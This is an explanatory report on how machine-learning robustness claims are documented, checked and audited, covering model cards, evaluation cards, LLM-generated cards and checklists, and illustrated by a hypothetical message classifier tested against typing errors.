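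With the tool settings, a colleague can repeat the test, using the same program and random seed to insert exactly the same errors into the same messages. If the score then differs, something else has changed, such as a software library. Readers can also see from the note that this was the test set's first use, so repeated testing has not weakened the evidence.

All of this would take up much of a two-page model card, so the card could give the claim, the result and the untested conditions, and link to the full entry. Extending a document that teams already write also seems more practical than asking them for another one. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) takes this approach to security, proposing only a few extra questions for datasheets because they already cover some of the relevant information.

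A supplier may not want to publish every detail, because listing the exact misspellings that get a message marked as urgent would help customers who want to jump the queue. It could publish the result and keep the test messages private, but an outsider would then have to trust its figures or ask for access to check them.

### Formats that document the evaluation itself

Evaluation is only one part of a model card. Two newer formats with confusingly similar names focus on it. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of the tests a developer ran on a general-purpose model. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that collects published results from many sources and adds information about how to interpret them.

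| | EvalCards (Dhar and colleagues) | Evaluation Cards (Reuel and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Main fields | Types of input and output, languages, capability results, safety results, outside risk assessments, footnotes | Purpose and limits of the benchmark, settings of each test run, score, who reported it, model details |
| Who fills it in | The developer | Mostly software, from existing records |
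| Intended reader | Developers, users and oversight bodies | Researchers in one view, policymakers and other non-specialists in another |
| Trial | Sample cards for three models | Interviews with 12 people and a collection covering 5,816 models |
| Where robustness could go | Extra rows or footnotes | A separate benchmark or part of one |

An EvalCard lists the ability, benchmark, metric and score for each capability test. It also separates results obtained without worked examples in the prompt from those obtained with other prompting methods. A developer could add a second row for a version of the same benchmark that contains typing errors. But the card has no fields for the error rate, the interval or the acceptance criterion, so the developer would have to put them in the footnotes, which have the same problems as other free text.

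Dhar and colleagues filled in the three sample cards themselves, using public documents about OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Gemini Flash 2.0. Metrics and prompting methods were often hard to find. For OLMo 2, the safety result was a single average over six datasets, so the card couldn't show which risks the model handled badly. An average over several perturbations would hide weaknesses in the same way. Dhar and colleagues didn't test the format with developers or readers, and they say its usefulness "remains to be established".

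Reuel and colleagues trace each score to the exact test behind it. For example, they trace a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" to accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. A version of a benchmark with typos added could be listed separately in this structure, so that readers would not mistake its score for the score on the original.

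The software also warns readers when scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5% between setups or between organisations, and lists the settings that differ. This helps readers spot a change of harness. However, the threshold is the same for every test and ignores sampling error, so a small test could trigger a warning by chance. The software also checks whether the settings for the randomness and maximum length of the model's answers are missing, but it doesn't check for the random seed, which the message company would need to recreate its typing errors.

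Interviewees generally liked Evaluation Cards, and one policy specialist said the cards saved a huge amount of time. (The paper's abstract counts 10 interviews instead of 12.) Reuel and colleagues plan a systematic usability study after release. The evidence so far shows that some intended readers like the format, but not that it helps them make better decisions.

Neither format starts from a claim about a particular product, so both are more useful for choosing between general-purpose models than for checking whether the message classifier met its 5-point limit. If the company replaced the classifier with a hosted language model, it could use an evaluation card to narrow down the candidates and its own robustness entry to decide whether the chosen model is good enough.

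### Writing at each stage or at release

The ABOUT ML guide treats documentation as something a team does throughout a project, as well as a document it publishes. Developers often wait until a model is ready for release to write documentation. The guide builds on datasheets, model cards and FactSheets, and was produced by the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups.

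Gebru and colleagues likewise advise teams to read all the datasheet questions before collecting any data, then answer each group of questions at the relevant stage, while the answers can still change the project. If the message team writes in March that all its messages come from the website, someone may suggest adding messages from phones, whereas on the day before release the team could only add a caveat.

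The date of each part of a robustness entry also affects how much a reader should trust it. If the team saves the claim at the requirements stage, anyone can check that the team set the 5-point limit before it had the result. The team would add the test data and severities when it builds the test, the settings and result when the gate runs, and the retest conditions before release. Monitoring would then show when the entry is out of date.

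Some evidence suggests that the arrangement of questions affects whether people answer them. Gebru and colleagues tried their datasheet with product teams at two large American technology companies. Teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in their own section, so the final version spreads them across the stages of the work. This observation was informal, and Gebru and colleagues give no figures for how much the change helped. Teams could likewise avoid a robustness entry that they have to fill in all at once.

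When a team writes its answers at each stage, the early ones go out of date if the plan changes, and somebody has to reconcile them before release. A small team with one simple model may do just as well by writing everything at the end, provided it has kept dated copies of the claim and the test results.

Software can do some of the writing, but the two groups disagree about how much. Arnold and colleagues expect development tools to fill in nearly the whole FactSheet. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because the questions are mainly meant to make people think about their data. For a robustness entry, software should record the versions, settings and results, since people make mistakes when copying numbers. People need to write the claim and the list of untested conditions. For example, a program can record that it inserted 2 errors per 100 characters, but a person has to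 add that some customers dictate their messages.

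## What published documentation contains and what helps developers write it

A company choosing a model for its product can start with the model card, but the card only helps if the developer wrote something useful in it. Several times since 2020, researchers have checked what developers write in these cards, mostly on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing trained models. The site displays each model's description file as its model card.

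### What the counts show

*Robustness Gym* includes a scan of all the models on the site in September 2020. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) rated 132 documents by hand against 22 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the document explains the evaluation data. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 search for safety-related words in the cards of heavily downloaded models. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares popular models with unpopular ones, using data collected in February 2026.

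| Date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | All 3,301 models on Hugging Face | 64.6% had a card, 27.9% had a card that wasn't empty, 6.0% had any evaluation information |
| 2023 | 50 Hugging Face cards, 24 GitHub cards, 28 company cards, 30 other GitHub descriptions | 18 of the 22 kinds of information appeared in fewer than half of the documents |
| January 2026 | The 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face | 99.6% had a card, 75.2% had safety-specific fields |
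| February 2026 | 66,909 Hugging Face models, all at least six months old and with at least two likes | Median card length was 451 words for the most-downloaded 10% and 234 for the least-downloaded 80% |

None of these figures is specific to robustness results, but some set an upper limit on how often they were reported. A card with no evaluation information can't report a robustness test, so at most 6% of the models in 2020 had a card that reported one. In the 2023 sample, fewer than half of the documents gave any evaluation statistics.

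Liang and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger set of 32,111 model cards. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automatic card writing, reports that they found sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

The rise in the share of models with a card, from 64.6% to 99.6%, probably overstates the improvement, because the first figure covers every model on the site and the second only the most popular. A card also doesn't guarantee documentation, since 1,211 of the 2,133 cards in 2020 were empty. Bhat and colleagues found that Hugging Face cards contained about as much information as GitHub descriptions with no mention of model cards, even though Hugging Face offers guidance and training material on writing cards.

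Some robustness results may be in research papers that the documentation links to. Of the 132 documents in the 2023 sample, 45 linked to a paper without summarising it, and Bhat and colleagues generally did not follow such links. A customer who reads the paper may find a robustness test, but would have to check that it covers the version being offered.

Keyword searches have a different weakness, which is that a matching word does not show that anyone ran a test. Chae and colleagues found words related to information security in the cards of 288 of the 500 models, more than for any other category, and that category could include adversarial attacks. But many safety sections contained only general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", and did not describe how the developers had tested the model or when its safeguards failed.

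A model's popularity is also a poor guide to whether its card reports test results. Wu and colleagues found that popular models had longer cards with more code examples and more links to papers, but listing performance results in the card's structured metadata made a negligible difference to popularity. Among the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied, downloads had almost no relationship with the number of safety-related words. The developer mattered more. Meta and Google used more of these words than the Chinese company Alibaba did for its Qwen models.

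### What the longest cards leave out

*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) examined 48 model cards that should be among the best. The researchers started with the 1,000 most popular of 944,178 Hugging Face models, then kept only English cards with at least 1,000 words of description, excluded models adapted from other models, and allowed one card per organisation. A language model sorted the text of each card into standard sections, and the researchers corrected the result by hand. The table shows how many cards had nothing in the sections that matter most for robustness.

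| Part of the card | Empty in (of 48) | What the message company could write there |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measures | 7 | Accuracy drop with typing errors |
| Results for single factors | 14 | Drop for messages sent from phones |
| Out-of-scope uses | 19 | Transcribed phone calls |
| Factors tested | 27 | Typing errors, type of device |
| Estimates of uncertainty | 34 | 95% interval for the drop |
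| Preparation of the test data | 36 | How staff corrected the original errors |
| Results for combined factors | 44 | Drop for long messages sent from phones |

More than half of the cards named no factors that the developers had tested. Thirty-four had results in the section for single factors, but only 21 named any factors, so some of these results were probably overall scores. Most cards gave no estimate of uncertainty. Shorter cards and those for less popular models are likely to have more gaps.

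A good model card can give a company a list of conditions to test. Bhat and colleagues single out Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that detects people, bags and faces in images. The card warns that the model may not work as expected on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects with more than 20% of their area hidden, or dark pictures. The developers of one language model described it only as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model", so a reader can't tell whether it suits news, reviews or social media posts.

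The PeopleNet card gives limits on size and hidden area that are precise enough to turn into tests. It also lists darkness as a risk, but a company that wants to count people in a dimly lit car park would still have to try the model on its own pictures to find out how many people the model misses.

### Why documentation goes unwritten

Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 practitioners from AI platform companies, large technology companies and consulting firms for *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*. Fourteen were data scientists or machine learning engineers. Chang and Custis work for the Partnership on AI, which produced the ABOUT ML guide. They looked for people whose jobs involved documentation, so the interviews may not capture why other developers avoid it altogether.

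One of the most common problems was that people saw little value in writing documentation. Some engineers preferred technical projects because documentation didn't count towards their performance reviews or promotion. A participant who led documentation work at a large company said model cards gave their writers very little benefit, and that people who already had the information in their heads would ask, "why do I have to take the time to write it?" Some companies also saw no clear return on the effort and, because no regulation required it, put other work first.

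Managers and clients often set aside no time for documentation, which one startup founder called a "luxury". Gathering the information could take longer than writing it up. One data scientist had to write new code to answer each question about a dataset and ask several people about a single feature. Someone documenting a robustness test months later would have similar trouble finding out which program inserted the typing errors and at what rate.

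Writers were also unsure who would read the documentation. Nobody would read it if it was too long, but a shorter version might leave out the model's limitations. Engineers found it particularly hard to explain technical results to people with no background in machine learning.

Participants also described problems with ownership, mainly because people changed teams or left. In one case, a model changed many times within a few months and then its owner left the company, which made the documentation hard to update. Large companies had this problem most often, especially when they tried to document older models.

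Templates helped participants get started, and nine used public ones such as model cards or FactSheets. They still struggled with questions about how others might use or misuse a model because, as one put it, "we don't know what we don't know". A team listing untested conditions in a robustness entry would face the same difficulty.

Several participants described practices that helped them write documentation. Some companies required it before the pre-launch review or made it a required project deliverable. One engineer's team assigned it as a task like any other, so he got credit for finishing it. Other participants added rough notes to a file throughout the project and tidied them at the end of each stage.

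The message company could combine these ideas by having its release gate reject any version without a robustness entry. A program can only check that the entry exists and its fields are filled in, so a colleague would still have to read it.

These recommendations rest on what participants said had worked for them. Chang and Custis did not compare documents written with and without them, and left testing the recommendations to future work. One participant also said documentation made models more robust, but the benefit they described came from testing models rigorously before putting them into use, so a team that writes good documentation without running those tests would not get that benefit.

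### Prompts inside the notebook

Bhat and colleagues built DocML, a tool that prompts data scientists to write the model card while they develop the model. It works in JupyterLab, a program for editing computational notebooks, which combine code, results and notes in one document.

DocML opens a panel next to the notebook with the sections of a model card. Hovering over a section title shows a short description of what to include, and links lead to good examples. The user writes each section in the notebook itself, and DocML collects the sections into a card. If any sections are still empty when the user exports the card, DocML notifies them.

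DocML also links sections of the card to the code they describe, so a reader can go from the evaluation section to the evaluation code. The tool recognises common functions for steps such as cleaning data, training and evaluation, and users can correct its mistakes. Teams can add their own sections, so the message company could add one for robustness and link it to the code that inserts typing errors.

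Bhat and colleagues tested DocML with 16 people who had experience with notebooks. Eight used the tool and eight worked without it. All had learned about model cards beforehand. Each participant received notebooks with poor, incomplete cards and had two tasks of about 20 minutes each. In the first, they chose between two models and completed the card for their choice. In the second, they built a new model from different features and updated the card. The first card contradicted the notebook in three places, but the researchers did not tell participants this.

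Three people in the DocML group added information about ethics, for example that the model used race as a feature, while nobody in the other group did. This is weak evidence that the prompts made the difference. If the same three people would have written about ethics with or without the tool, there would still be a 10% chance that all of them were in the DocML group. One of the three also could not use DocML until the end of the second task because of a technical problem.

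DocML did not help people find the planted mistakes. The group using it fixed 9 of a possible 24 and the other group fixed 10, and no participant found all three. People doing the same kind of review could easily miss an outdated robustness figure.

DocML seems more useful for keeping documents consistent and finding code. In the first task, six of the eight people without it corrected the card but left the notebook's own notes unchanged, so the two no longer matched. Six of the eight in the DocML group avoided this because the tool builds the card from the notebook. Several people without the tool also scrolled for a long time to find the code behind a section, while all but one of the DocML group used the tool's navigation bar.

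The study was too short to show whether people keep responding to prompts after months of use. It also had no robustness section, so it can't show whether a prompt would lead anyone to run a robustness test they had not planned.

### Cards written by language models

Some of the engineers Chang and Custis interviewed wanted software to gather the information for them. Language models can now read a research paper and a folder of code and produce a full card within minutes, which removes much of the tedious work. The card's accuracy depends on the model and on how researchers measure it.

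Zhang and colleagues tested ten language models on 2,541 cases, each with a paper, its code and a Hugging Face page. The models wrote cards for AI models and datasets from the paper alone. The best one, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, received an average score of 4.55 out of 5 for its model cards from three other language models acting as judges. It filled in 78.6% of the fields completed in the reference cards. GPT-5-Mini scored 4.28 but filled in only 21.6% of those fields, so a card can receive a high score while leaving out most of the information.

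The scores are rough for several reasons. Language models also wrote the reference cards, using all three sources. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct selected the evidence for those cards, and another Qwen model was one of the judges. Both choices could have favoured the winner. In a separate check on 100 cases, two human experts gave one version of the reference cards average scores of 4.48 and 3.67, which suggests that scores depend a lot on the judge.

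Missing information is a particular concern for robustness. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models the code and the Hugging Face page as well as the paper, the scores barely improved. They conclude that the models overlook details in long documents. A robustness test in a paper's appendix might therefore never reach the card. The researchers recommend treating generated cards as drafts for people to check.

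Toma and colleagues used more of the material a development team would have. For each of the 48 models described above, they removed the existing card and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the paper, if there was one, and the other readable files. They told it to cite a source for every piece of information and to write "Insufficient information" when the sources were not enough. Other language models then helped check the facts in each section against the files.

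The checkers found no mistakes in 26 of the 48 cards. The other 22 each had one to three incorrect sections out of 34. This is a low error rate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was itself one of the checkers. Toma and colleagues did not verify the flagged mistakes by hand, and the checkers may have missed others. A section marked "Insufficient information" contains no false statement, so a card could pass this check while leaving out most of what a customer needs.

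About 60% of the flagged mistakes were mismatches between the card and the source it cited, such as a wrong dataset size. The sources also sometimes disagreed with each other. For OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper large-v3, the generated card gave 80 frequency channels for the audio input and cited the paper, while the model's configuration file specified 128. The paper probably describes an earlier version. A generator could make the same mistake with robustness by copying an accuracy drop from a paper into the card of a newer model that nobody has tested.

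About another 23% of the mistakes were claims that the sources did not support. Toma and colleagues found the same problem when they manually checked the tool that sorted existing cards into standard sections. They had told it to add nothing, but 147 of the 1,440 sections contained invented or misread information. For one DeepSeek model, it added broad claims about safety practices that the original card did not mention. A claim like "the model is robust to minor spelling errors" would look equally natural in a card whether or not anyone had checked it.

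Generated cards filled some gaps that developers had left. For example, 25 of the 48 contained an estimate of uncertainty, compared with 14 of the developers' cards. But 20 generated cards had no results for single factors, compared with 14 of the developers' cards. In some cases the developers probably knew of results that were not in the files, although the generator may also have missed some.

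The sources largely determined what the generator could report. For the 26 models that had a paper, Toma and colleagues generated the cards again without it. Of these 26 new cards, 23 had no results for single factors and 25 had no estimate of uncertainty. The remaining files described how to load and run the model but contained few test results.

A generator therefore works best with a pipeline that already stores its results. If the message company supplied the log from its release gate, a language model could report the accuracy drop with typing errors and explain why version 2.0 failed. A simple program could check that every figure in the card appears in the log for the same version, and a person could read the rest. The log contains nothing about messages that customers dictate, so the correct entry for them is "not tested" until someone tests them.

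## Checklists: what they ask about robustness and whether they work

A model card can contain the words "not tested", but somebody still has to notice the gap and decide whether to release the system anyway. A checklist can force that decision if the team has to complete it at a fixed point, such as the pre-release review. How well this works depends a lot on what counts as an answer, because some questions require a test result and others can be answered with just "yes".

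Four published lists cover robustness or something close to it. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) sets out 28 tests for teams that run machine learning products, based on experience at Google. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists the common mistakes researchers make when they test defences against adversarial attacks. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a group of independent experts set up by the European Commission, wrote the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), which contains questions for organisations that develop, buy or use AI. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023) contains 30 recommendations for AI tools in healthcare.

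| | ML Test Score | Carlini and colleagues | ALTAI | FUTURE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Engineers who build and run the system | Researchers who propose a defence, and reviewers of their paper | A mixed team, such as developers, legal and procurement staff, front-line users and managers | Developers, with clinicians, technicians and others |
| When | Repeatedly, before and after release | Before claiming that the defence works | No fixed point | From design to deployment |
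| Robustness topics | Slices, outdated models, faulty input data | Attacks of a kind the researchers specify | Attacks, faults, accuracy, fallback plans | Differences in equipment, procedures, staff and patients |
| Evidence | A documented manual test or an automatic one | Attack results, accuracy without attacks, code and the trained model | The organisation's own answers | An inventory of variations and an evaluation study, with no minimum result |

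### What earns a point

The ML Test Score has the clearest rules about what counts as done. Its tests fall into four sections of seven: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and sharing the documented results, and a full point for a system that runs the test automatically and repeatedly. The team adds up the points in each section, and the lowest total is the final score:

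score = min(data, model, infrastructure, monitoring).

If the message company has 4 points for data, 5 for its model, 3.5 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring, its score is 1, the lowest of the four. Breck and colleagues interpret that score as a sign that the system's reliability may have serious gaps. A score between 3 and 5 suits mission-critical systems, and anything above 5 is exceptional.

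Taking the minimum of the section scores stops the company from making up for poor monitoring with more model tests, so automating another model test would leave the score at 1. Breck and colleagues write that implementing any test will raise the score, but under their own rule only tests in the weakest section can.

Several of the tests are relevant to robustness. Under these tests, the team should check the model's quality on important slices of the data, measure how much worse an old model performs, compare live inputs with the values it expects, and release new models to a small share of users first.

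However, none of the 28 tests involves perturbing an input or attacking the model. A system could earn the maximum score of 7 without ever being tested on a misspelled word. The message company could count its typing-error test under slices, but nothing in the list would prompt the company to write that test.

A team also earns points for running a test, whatever the result. Version 2.0 of the message classifier failed its robustness test, but the company would still earn a point for the automatic gate that blocked it. This is reasonable for a score that measures engineering practice, but a customer should not read it as a measure of the classifier's robustness.

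### Lists that accept "yes"

ALTAI covers more kinds of failure than the ML Test Score but requires less evidence. Its section on technical robustness and safety deals with security, general safety, accuracy, and reliability. Most of the questions begin with "Did you", such as "Did you red-team/pentest the system?" (that is, have people try to break it). A company could answer "yes" whether it spent an afternoon or three months on this testing.

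Some of the questions would be useful to the message company. One is whether the data represent the environment where the system will run, which might lead someone to mention the new phone app. Another is whether the company has a way to decide when a change to the system calls for a new robustness review. But no question requires the company to state a robustness claim or report a test result.

The expert group wanted the questions to make people think, and recommended that a team with varied expertise answer them together. Organisations can choose the questions that suit their system and add others. According to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020), more than 350 stakeholders took part in a pilot of an earlier version. The pilot collected feedback on the list, including through 50 in-depth interviews with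 companies, but did not test whether the list made systems safer.

According to the Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*, an online version gives recommendations and turns the answers into a chart of how well the organisation thinks its system meets each of seven requirements. A buyer who sees only the chart would therefore see only the seller's own assessment, and the expert group does not guarantee that a system with good results meets the requirements.

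FUTURE-AI gives more practical help with choosing robustness tests. Its three robustness recommendations are to list the variations the tool will encounter, train it on representative data, and evaluate it under realistic variations. All three are "highly recommended" for both research prototypes and tools that clinics will use.

For the first step, developers of a tool that reads X-rays would consult clinicians, technicians and equipment makers. They would list differences between machines, imaging procedures and operators, as well as faults such as blur from a patient moving. They would also consider the setting, because an emergency department may produce poorer images when busy. Each entry could become a test, but the developers would still have to decide how large a drop in performance is acceptable.

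Experts developed the recommendations by repeatedly rating and discussing drafts. By the final vote, the group had 117 members from 50 countries, and less than 5% of them disagreed with any recommendation. This agreement is good evidence that the advice seems sensible to people who know the field, but not that developers who follow it build more robust tools.

*Applying AI to Structured Real-World Data for Pharmacovigilance Purposes*, a review of research on monitoring the safety of medicines, included FUTURE-AI's item on sources of data variation among its criteria for judging published work. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* treats FUTURE-AI mainly as guidance for anticipating what a tool will need before it reaches clinics, rather than for reporting results.

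The experts disagreed about whether developers should always test medical tools against adversarial attacks. Many considered this a matter of cybersecurity. The final version still lists attacks among the variations that developers might consider, but it puts the advice to evaluate protection against malicious attacks under data protection. A hospital could follow this division by having its clinical team test the tool on poor images and its security specialists test it against attacks.

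### Why attacks need a specialist

The checklist by Carlini and colleagues starts from a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For the message company, the attacker might be a customer who wants a routine question marked as urgent, knows how the spelling corrector works, and can change up to three letters.

In its threat model, a company should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, because it can't count on keeping its method secret. It can keep a small secret, such as a random number, if the number is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by using the system. The threat model also limits what counts as a failure of the defence. If the company claims only that the defence withstands changes to three letters, an attacker who rewrites the whole message has not disproved that claim, although the company may still want to know that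 the attack works.

Testing for typing errors is simpler because the company only needs an average over a sample of messages. A test against attacks has to find the worst change for each input. One common measure is the average over all inputs *x* of

max L(*f*(*x′*), *y*) over every *x′* with d(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε,

where *y* is the correct answer, L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and ε again limits the distance d between the original and changed inputs.

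Testers usually can't calculate this maximum exactly because there are too many possible changes to try, so they use an attack to search for a bad one. If the attack is weak, it misses the worst changes and the model looks more robust than it is. Trying random changes is a particularly weak way to search. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem.

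Many attacks on image classifiers use gradients. A gradient shows how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the model's error, so the attacker can repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that increases the error most. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of ten brightness levels. Most tiny changes disappear in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to choose a direction. Larger changes that fool the model may still exist, but this attack won't find them.

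This problem is called gradient masking. An attacker who knows about the rounding can train a similar model without it, find images that fool that model, and try them on the defended one. These images often fool both models. The attacker can also query the defended model many times and watch how its answers change, which requires no gradient. A failed attack is little evidence of robustness unless the attack was adapted to the defence.

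The same thing can happen with text. Suppose the message company adds a filter that removes unusual symbols, then tests it with a standard attack that inserts them. The attack will always fail. But a customer who knows about the filter would use ordinary letters instead, so the company learns almost nothing from the test about how well the classifier would resist that customer.

Carlini and colleagues include several checks that can expose a weak attack. An attack that takes many small steps should succeed more often than one that takes a single step, and allowing larger changes should raise the success rate. If the attacker may change every picture enough to turn it plain grey, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing. If the classifier still scores 60%, the attack is faulty.

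Testers should also combine attacks separately for each example. Suppose one attack fools a model on 50 of 100 pictures and a second attack fools it on the other 50. Accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but an attacker who can try both will fool the model every time. The correct calculation is

accuracy under attack = (1/*n*) Σᵢ minₐ *c*(*i*, *a*),

where *n* is the number of examples, and *c*(*i*, *a*) is 1 if the model gets example *i* right under attack *a* and 0 if it doesn't.

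A team without specialists could run most of these checks but would have more trouble inventing a new attack on its own defence. Carlini and colleagues warn that people who have spent months building a defence easily convince themselves that it works, and advise them to try as hard as they can to break it.

Researchers may miss weaknesses in their own defence even when they adapt their attacks to it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences. For each one, researchers read the paper for signs of a remaining weakness, then built an attack for that particular defence. They got past all thirteen, although the original teams had also tried to adapt their attacks and could honestly have ticked a checklist box about doing so.

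This is a good reason to keep part of the evaluation separate from ordinary development. If the message company wants to claim that its classifier resists deliberate misspellings, it should ask a specialist who did not build the defence to attack it. The company doesn't need the specialist yet, because its current claim excludes deliberate misspellings.

The specialist would need the complete system, including the spelling corrector. Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing code and trained models for the same reason. In one earlier study, researchers spent five times as long rebuilding defences as testing their security.

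### Whether checklists change what people do

Breck and colleagues discussed their list with 36 teams at Google and found that no single test was used by more than 80% of them. The discussions had some effects. One team realised during its interview that it could not tell whether its worldwide service was performing badly in a single country. Another team was sure its speech system could not be biased because it worked only with sound waves. When the interviewers asked whether it had checked the system on African American Vernacular English, the team agreed that it had more work to do.

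Both teams had overlooked a condition that a robustness test could cover. But the interviewers could ask a follow-up question when the first answer was too confident, and a team filling in a form wouldn't get that question. The paper also doesn't report how many teams later added tests or whether their systems failed less often.

In 2019, the NeurIPS conference began requiring authors to complete a checklist on reproducibility, meaning whether other people could repeat their work. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021) reported that code accompanied nearly 75% of accepted papers in 2019, up from less than 50% the year before.

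In 2019 the conference also introduced a policy encouraging authors to submit code, and there was no comparison group without the checklist, so it's unclear how much of the increase the checklist caused. The checklist answers also showed a limit of self-assessment. Authors marked error bars as "not applicable" for 36% of papers, which seems high for a conference where most papers report experiments.

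Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklist responses from four language-processing conferences held in 2020 and 2021. Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but this correlation doesn't show that checklists improve papers, because careful authors may write better papers and also have more items to tick. The correlation did not hold for papers with "yes" for every item, and the researchers suspect that some of those answers were inaccurate.

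They also found signs that authors reported more information after the checklist was introduced, but they compared authors' own answers with rates that researchers had observed in earlier papers. If authors tend to answer "yes" too readily, this comparison would show an improvement even if the papers had not changed.

Boyd (2021) came closer to measuring an effect in *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*. She asked engineers to think aloud while they worked with an unfamiliar dataset that had ethical problems, and gave some of them a datasheet. Those with the datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often. Because everyone worked with the same data, the datasheet is a more likely explanation for this difference than it would be in a survey. The study was small, though, and engineers who notice a problem may not go on to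 fix it.

The CheckList user study may be the most relevant result for robustness. Giving people a written list of capabilities more than doubled the number of bugs they found, although it mainly led them to test capabilities other than robustness. In the DocML trial, by contrast, prompts to document a model did not help people find planted mistakes. A list seems more likely to help when it suggests something specific to try.

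None of these studies measured whether a checklist or datasheet made a system more robust. To start testing this, researchers could give several teams the same image classifier, which fails on dark pictures, and randomly choose half of the teams to receive a robustness checklist. They could then count how many teams in each group found the problem and how many refused to release the model.

### Box-ticking and lists that fit the work

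People can complete a checklist without doing the thinking behind it. Carlini and colleagues expected this, and the first item on their list is "Do not mindlessly follow this list". They warn that a useless defence could satisfy every item and that some of the strongest defences do not.

A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) includes the researchers' answers to this checklist. For the item on accuracy without attacks, they wrote "We reported". For the threat model, they mostly described what their defence does not contain, and didn't state the attacker's goals or how much the attacker may change an input. Other answers are more useful. For example, they named an attack designed for their model and pointed to a graph showing that another attack had run for long enough. A reviewer would learn much more from those answers than from a tick, but would still have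 to read the paper to judge the tests.

Critics have raised a similar concern about fairness toolkits, software packages for measuring and reducing unfair differences in a model's results. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues asked 30 practitioners to develop a model and studied how they worked. The toolkits had both good and bad effects on their work. A team may calculate the measures its toolkit offers and give less thought to other harms. Similarly, a robustness toolkit with many tests for spelling mistakes could lead the message company to overlook customers who dictate their messages.

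*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examines its title question for papers at a large 2025 conference on language processing. It covers what researchers declare about their papers, so it can't establish whether product teams treat a release checklist the same way.

Checklists may work better when their users help write them. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. They concluded that a checklist could turn informal habits into a regular process and support employees already raising concerns, but that it would need to fit the way teams already work and its success would depend on the organisation's culture.

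This advice is plausible, but Madaio and colleagues did not compare their checklist with one written without practitioners, or measure whether it made any product fairer. Their study shows what practitioners thought would help them, while Balayn and colleagues watched for problems as people used existing tools. The findings are compatible, because a tool that fits a team's work well could still narrow the team's attention.

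The interviews at Google offer some indirect support for making checks fit existing work. Many teams released new models to a few users first, usually because their release software made this easy. One team without such software tried a staged release once and found it so painful that they said they would never do it again. That team would probably have answered "no" to a checklist item about staged releases, however well it was worded.

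### Rewriting a weak question

The question "Was robustness tested?" can have many of these problems. The team behind version 2.0 of the message classifier could honestly answer "yes" even though that version failed, and so could a team that inserted three spelling mistakes by hand. The question also leaves out what should happen next.

A better item would be:

> For each robustness claim, state the claim and the date the team agreed to it. Give the result with its interval, the system version and a link to the test log, or write "not tested". Then state whether the company will release the system, release it with limits, or hold it back, and name the person who decided.

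The table shows how the company could answer, with an invented decision to continue the example.

| Part of the item | Answer for version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Claim | With typing errors at the inbox rate, accuracy falls by at most 5 points and the upper end of the 95% interval is below 5. Agreed on 2 March 2026. |
| Result | Drop of 4.0 points, 95% interval 2.85 to 5.15. Failed. Classifier 2.0 with spelling corrector 3.4, test log of 14 September 2026. |
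| Decision | Hold back. The head of customer support wants the team to fix how the corrector handles product names, then retest on new messages. |

The company could add this item to its existing review before each release. Someone who did not run the test should open the log and check that the version and figures match, because a busy team could easily copy the answer from the previous release.

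The item would not reveal conditions the test left out, such as autocorrect mistakes. For a second item, support staff could name one change that customers are likely to make and the team has not tested. This is a specific question for people with relevant experience, whereas "Did you consider other conditions?" is easy to answer with another "yes".

Both items should allow "not tested" as an answer. If that answer always blocked a release, teams would have a reason to run a token test and write "yes" instead. The head of customer support could accept an untested condition for a tool that only sorts messages for staff to read, but reject it if the company planned to send automatic replies.

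## Audits and legal duties that call for robustness evidence

Suppose the message company fixes how its spelling corrector handles product names and tests version 2.1 on 2,000 new messages. Typing errors lower accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 4.2, so the version passes the release gate. A business that wants to license the classifier could still ask whether this result is enough to support the company's claim.

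A test produces an observation, in this case that version 2.1 lost 3.2 points on these messages with these errors. An audit judges whether the evidence supports the claim. Owotogbe and colleagues add that the judgement should state its scope and limitations.

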